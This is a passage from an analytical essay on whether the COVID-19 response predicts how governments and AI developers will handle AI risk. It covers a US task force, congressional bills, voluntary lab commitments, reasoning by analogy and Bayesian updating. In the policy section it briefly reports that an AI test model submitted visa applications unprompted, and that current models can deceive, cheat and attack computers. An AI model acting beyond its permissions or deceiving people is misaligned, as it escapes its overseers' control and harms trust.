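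In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action came after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told companies to report such incidents and set itself a 120-day deadline; *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) covers its first meeting. In this case, at least, the government responded to a minor incident rather than waiting for a disaster.

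The White House also seems to want to control the information. By November, staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The White House similarly tightened its control over health officials in February 2020. Officials who test dangerous models are useful only if they can report findings the president does not want to hear.

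Congress has moved from vague statements to detailed bills, but by early December it had passed none of the three most serious ones, which Hashim and colleagues compare. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research; makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |
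| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without the government's approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and only one is a Republican. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other rules would take 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those rules would not take effect until July 2028. Amodei's 6 to 12 months run out by September 2027, so unless he is too pessimistic, the rules would be at least ten months late.

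Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow AI development in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks researchers would learn far more from an extra year now than in 2023. If he is right, AI differs from a fast-growing epidemic, in which an early week of restrictions is worth more than a late one.

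The argument works for technical research but not for institutions. Governments could have trained inspectors, written laws and negotiated with China in 2023, since none of that required a dangerous model. Instead they are doing much of it after the incidents.

The prediction that governments act only after visible harm is about half right. California and the EU acted early, and Washington acted after only small harms. Its response has so far relied mostly on voluntary measures, and there is no way to know yet whether it would have been stronger after a disaster.

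### Have developers changed what they do?

A strong late reaction has to involve people changing what they do, as when they stayed away from shops in 2020. The equivalent for AI would be developers holding back models, or capabilities growing more slowly than they otherwise would have.

Some developers have made sacrifices. OpenAI paused its own training, and Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic postponed training its next model until at least January. It has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is slightly generous, because bank supervisors work for the state and can call on its powers, while Anthropic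 chose to admit its evaluators.

Other evidence points the other way. On the day of the accord, according to Basu, OpenAI launched a range of products that make AI more persistent and independent, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company probably believes both that it can reach that value and that the risks are real.

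Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, finds this suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its head, called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown does favor the leading company, and Amodei himself writes that a coordinated one would spare developers from giving up commercial advantage. But Altman and Musk, whose companies had more to gain from catching up, also backed the idea, which is hard to explain if its only purpose was to protect Anthropic's lead. Karpf's stronger argument is that companies should not set their own limits, whatever their motives, and the conflict of interest he describes is a good reason to give the job to someone else.

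Amodei's proposal is also milder than its title suggests. He says that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he wants the law to set speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Postponing one training run from late November to January gains roughly five weeks only if the company doesn't make up the time later.

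The next evidence will be whether the six companies keep the promises they made in early December. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are supposed to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. But the promises are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract with an auditor to meet the first deadline and keep training its next model at full speed.

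## How much can one case show?

People who use COVID to predict how societies will handle AI are arguing by analogy. The response to AI has resembled the response to the pandemic in some ways and differed from it in others, and a few months of resemblance cannot show how it will continue. Philosophers and historians have studied how arguments by analogy go wrong, and probability theory shows how much one case should change anyone's mind.

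### Which similarities matter

In an argument from analogy, we start with two things that are alike in some known ways and conclude that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve things that lightning and laboratory electricity had in common, such as their colour, their crooked path and their power to melt metal. Metal points attracted electricity in the laboratory, so he guessed, correctly, that they would attract lightning too.

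An analogy can't be judged just by counting similarities, because some similarities make the conclusion less likely. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that Mars might have had life too. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But it was more likely to have life then, because microbes survive in Antarctica in spite of the cold.

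In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test. The features two things share must be causally linked to the predicted feature, and no known difference between the two things may remove an essential part of that link. Franklin's argument would fail this test, since he knew of no cause that connected his twelve properties to the thirteenth. Paul Bartha later proposed a looser test, in which the arguer explains what connects the features in the familiar case and then checks whether the same connection could hold in the new one. The connection can be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof, and only differences that would break it count against the argument.

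By this test, a failure on COVID is relevant to AI if its causes carry over, even though a virus is alive and software is not. The causes of the neglected stockpiles probably carry over, but those of the delay in February 2020, when cases were doubling within days, do so less. The argument that governments failed on COVID and so will fail on AI is therefore several arguments, one for each cause of the failure, and some may be good and others bad.

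Nobody knows well why some countries handled COVID-19 worse than others. Even Bollyky and colleagues could not explain most of the variation in infections between countries, so anyone who names the reason for a country's failure is partly guessing.

Bartha also claims only that a good analogy makes a conclusion worth investigating. Darwin thought the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable in "some very slight degree", and then looked for other evidence. Franklin ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity by calling for an experiment. Nobody can safely run a similar experiment to find out whether governments would cope with a takeoff.

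### How leaders have used history

Political scientists have long argued over whether leaders think with historical analogies or just use them to justify decisions they have already made. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam, and concluded that analogies shaped the decisions themselves. Two of the three most important analogies encouraged officials to fight: Korea, where American troops had driven back a communist invasion, and the 1938 Munich agreement, which had failed to satisfy Hitler. The third, Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, was a warning against fighting.

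Leaders often choose their analogies badly. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) summarises the historian Ernest May's finding that policymakers tend to take the first comparison that comes to mind without checking whether it fits. The political scientist Robert Jervis added that they remember how an event turned out without looking closely at why. Leaders are especially likely to cite events they lived through, and nearly everyone who will make decisions about AI in the next few years lived through COVID.

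A weak analogy can still persuade people. In three experiments with 4,444 Americans, Blair and colleagues described a president's foreign policy decision and varied the reasons the president gave for it. Adding a historical analogy raised agreement that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The analogy worked better than an appeal to gut feeling and about as well as other reasoned justifications. The experiments did not cover technology policy, but politicians who compare AI with COVID would probably gain some support whether or not the comparison is sound.

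May and his Harvard colleague Richard Neustadt designed simple checks, which Donato (2024) describes in *A Framework for Foresight*. Officials should write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they should list the likenesses and differences, and keep talking if they can't find at least three of each. They should also put odds on the outcomes they expect, and ask what new evidence would change their minds. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers tested their analogies in roughly this way. They dropped less useful parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade but kept a comparison between a surprise attack on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, which helped dissuade Kennedy from bombing.

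American officials did much worse with a pandemic threat in 1976. In January, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a swine flu similar to the 1918 virus. Krause (2006) writes in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the memory of 1918 "loomed large", and the government decided to vaccinate every American by the autumn. It had vaccinated about a quarter of adults by December, when the programme ended. No epidemic came, and about 450 people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious nerve disorder that weakens the muscles, as a side effect.

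Harvey Fineberg, who wrote the official study of the 1976 swine flu episode with Neustadt, discusses it in ProPublica's *our goal should be to crush the curve*. In March of that year, most government experts privately put the chance of an epidemic at between 2% and 20%, but senior officials never asked them for a number. A memo that reached the president called an epidemic a "strong possibility". By late summer the experts thought it much less likely, but the government didn't reconsider. It could have made the vaccine and waited to see whether anyone needed it.

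Someone who knew only the 1976 case would conclude that governments overreact to pandemics, and someone who knew only February 2020 would conclude that they underreact.

### The nuclear comparison

AI governance researchers have drawn on nuclear weapons far longer than on COVID, and their work shows other uses for an analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons. Hatz searched academic databases and the web with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" alongside "artificial intelligence", read titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked reference lists. She excluded works that barely discussed a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed applying existing law to military AI.

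The 43 works deal with the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. Critics often object that AI is too different from a bomb for any of this to help, since software is harder to inspect than uranium, private companies lead the research, and AI has many peaceful uses. Hatz answers that authors use the comparison in three ways that don't need a close likeness. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how rivals behave. They draw warnings about what won't work. They also use it to make bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

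The United States put that plan to the United Nations in 1946, and it failed. One of the studies Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and warns that rivals will reject any AI agreement that does the same. This lesson depends more on the two cases being alike than Hatz suggests, because it applies to AI only if the same suspicion would cause an AI agreement to fail. Her review shows how researchers use the analogy but does not settle whether their conclusions are right.

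Her point about bold proposals holds up better, and it applies to COVID too. A single case is enough to prove that something is possible, and the response in 2020 showed that democracies can close most of their shops and schools to avoid a disaster. It is much harder to tell from one case how often governments would do it again, and several of the nuclear researchers admit that they have the same problem.

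### How far should one case move a belief?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, gives a rough answer. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that institutions would respond adequately to a new catastrophic risk. They think a record like that of COVID had a 60% chance of occurring if institutions are inadequate and a 30% chance if they are adequate. The new belief in adequacy is:

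(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = 33%

This assumes that COVID definitely bears on the question. Suppose instead that there is an even chance it does, and that if it doesn't, the record is 45% likely whether or not institutions are adequate. The chance of seeing the record is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.375 if institutions are adequate, and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.525 if they are not. The probability that institutions are adequate becomes 0.375 ÷ (0.375 + 0.525), or about 42%.

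| Chance that COVID bears on the question | Belief in an adequate response |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 75% | 38% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 0% | 50% |

Someone unsure about the comparison should therefore become somewhat more pessimistic, but not nearly as pessimistic as some writers became after 2020.

This calculation can easily go wrong in two ways. The first is counting the same evidence twice. The starting belief has to be what the person would think without COVID, but most people who pick a number today already have the pandemic in mind. The second is treating every country as a separate test. If ten governments failed independently and each failure was twice as likely under inadequacy, belief in adequacy would drop from 50% to about 0.1%. But governments copied one another in 2020, so ten failures may be little more informative than one or two.

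### Other cases

A second case can easily cancel the first. If belief that societies can coordinate adequately has fallen to 33%, one equally relevant success brings it back to 50%, provided that success is twice as likely if they can as if they can't. The choice of cases therefore matters at least as much as the arithmetic, and writers who think COVID has made people too gloomy have suggested several other cases.

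In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. This is probably the best example of the world restraining a profitable technology, but a few companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes.

Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the Y2K problem, repairing software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January. Some countries that spent far less also had few problems, so people cite Y2K both as a success and as a panic. The repairs were much easier to organise than a pause in AI would be, because they had a fixed deadline and each company that repaired its software protected itself.

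Asteroid tracking shows that governments can prepare for a catastrophe nobody alive has experienced. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and it had done so by 2011. But the search was cheap, threatened no industry, and needed only one willing country.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, and by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up those on their territory. Former enemies had cooperated over their most dangerous technology. But the new states badly needed money and help, and China and the leading AI companies do not.

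The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a better guide to what might follow a sudden AI disaster than to how governments handle a slow-building risk. Within seven weeks the United States had invaded Afghanistan and greatly expanded its surveillance powers. In 2003 it invaded Iraq, which had played no part in the attacks, so a forceful response can also be misdirected.

Climate change is the most discouraging case. Governments signed a treaty to limit it in 1992, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Climate change resembles AI in that each country profits from an activity that endangers everyone, but billions of people burn fuel, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI.

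Together these cases make it hard to defend the general claim that governments cannot handle catastrophic risks. They also suggest that governments do well when prevention costs little or businesses have something else to sell. That is bad news for AI, but people picked these six cases because they already knew the outcomes, and six cases picked that way could fit many patterns. One critic of Soares's argument about warning shots thinks success depends on other things, such as whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, whether a ready-made response exists and whether the harm comes at a definite moment. A defender of Soares replied that AI would require governments to do better than they ever have, so matching their record on Y2K would not be enough.

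A fairer way to choose cases would be to list serious risks first and then look up their outcomes. Even that list would leave out any disaster that nobody survived to record.

### Hindsight

People also judge a case differently once they know how it ended. Fineberg says that if swine flu had spread in the autumn of 1976, he and Neustadt would have had to write about the failure to vaccinate enough people. The officials would have made the same decision on the same evidence, but people would have blamed them for doing too little.

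Hindsight also affects how people remember their own predictions. Some members of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, say the community recognised COVID early. They sometimes offer this as a reason to trust its judgement on AI. A critic who checked the dates called the claim of early recognition "a complete myth".

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
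| 24–26 January | 37% of Americans in a poll are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US |
| 2 February | *The New York Times* reports that experts think a pandemic is increasingly likely |
| 25 February | The US CDC warns of severe disruption; San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
| 28 February | LessWrong's most prominent early post urging people to prepare appears |

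Defenders pointed out that Boris Johnson's aide Dominic Cummings credited the community with convincing him that Britain had to change its policy. The critic replied that this shows whom Cummings was reading, and that other people were giving similar warnings. Other defenders recalled private decisions, such as telling relatives to wear masks at airports or choosing whom to spend a lockdown with. A search of old posts would miss those decisions, but memories are also much easier than posts to embellish afterwards.

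This dispute is partly about what "early" means. On 28 February LessWrong was behind the American health agency but ahead of most Western governments, which did not lock down until March. That April, Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, made a similar distinction about effective altruists, whose movement overlaps with LessWrong. He thought many of them had been well ahead of most non-experts but weeks behind Britain's official scientific advisers. Noticing the danger early also didn't guarantee an accurate forecast, as Wei Dai's estimate of at least 190 million deaths shows.

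The community's record on COVID is therefore a poor reason to trust or dismiss its views on AI. A better test would compare every major prediction its members made, including the wrong ones, with predictions by similarly educated people outside it.

### What would each side have predicted?

If the COVID record is evidence that institutions are inadequate, a better record would have been evidence that they are adequate. In the 50% example, the actual record had a 45% chance of occurring and lowers belief in adequacy to 33%. A different record had a 55% chance and would have raised that belief to 64% (0.35 ÷ 0.55). Weighted by their chances, the two results average to the original 50%. The pandemic cannot test the view of someone who would have become more pessimistic whatever governments did.

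People can fit almost any response to COVID into the view they already hold. A pessimist can call a slow government negligent and a fast one panicked, while an optimist can attribute a disaster to bad luck and a success to good sense. A reader can't tell which view the events support until both sides say how likely those events were under each view.

Some parts of the record can't settle the argument. Krakovna and the people who believe in a late but strong reaction would both have expected governments to waste February, so the wasted month doesn't favour either view. They disagree about how well governments act once a danger is close, so March and the second wave are better evidence. Similarly, people who admire a strong reaction and people who fear one both expect governments to act forcefully in a crisis, so the lockdowns don't favour either side. They disagree about whether the measures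 did more good than harm, and only the studies of deaths and costs can help answer that.

People can still make forecasts about AI without the benefit of hindsight, which is no longer possible for 2020. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. Optimists and pessimists could write down now how likely they think the companies are to meet that deadline, and how much a missed deadline would change their minds.
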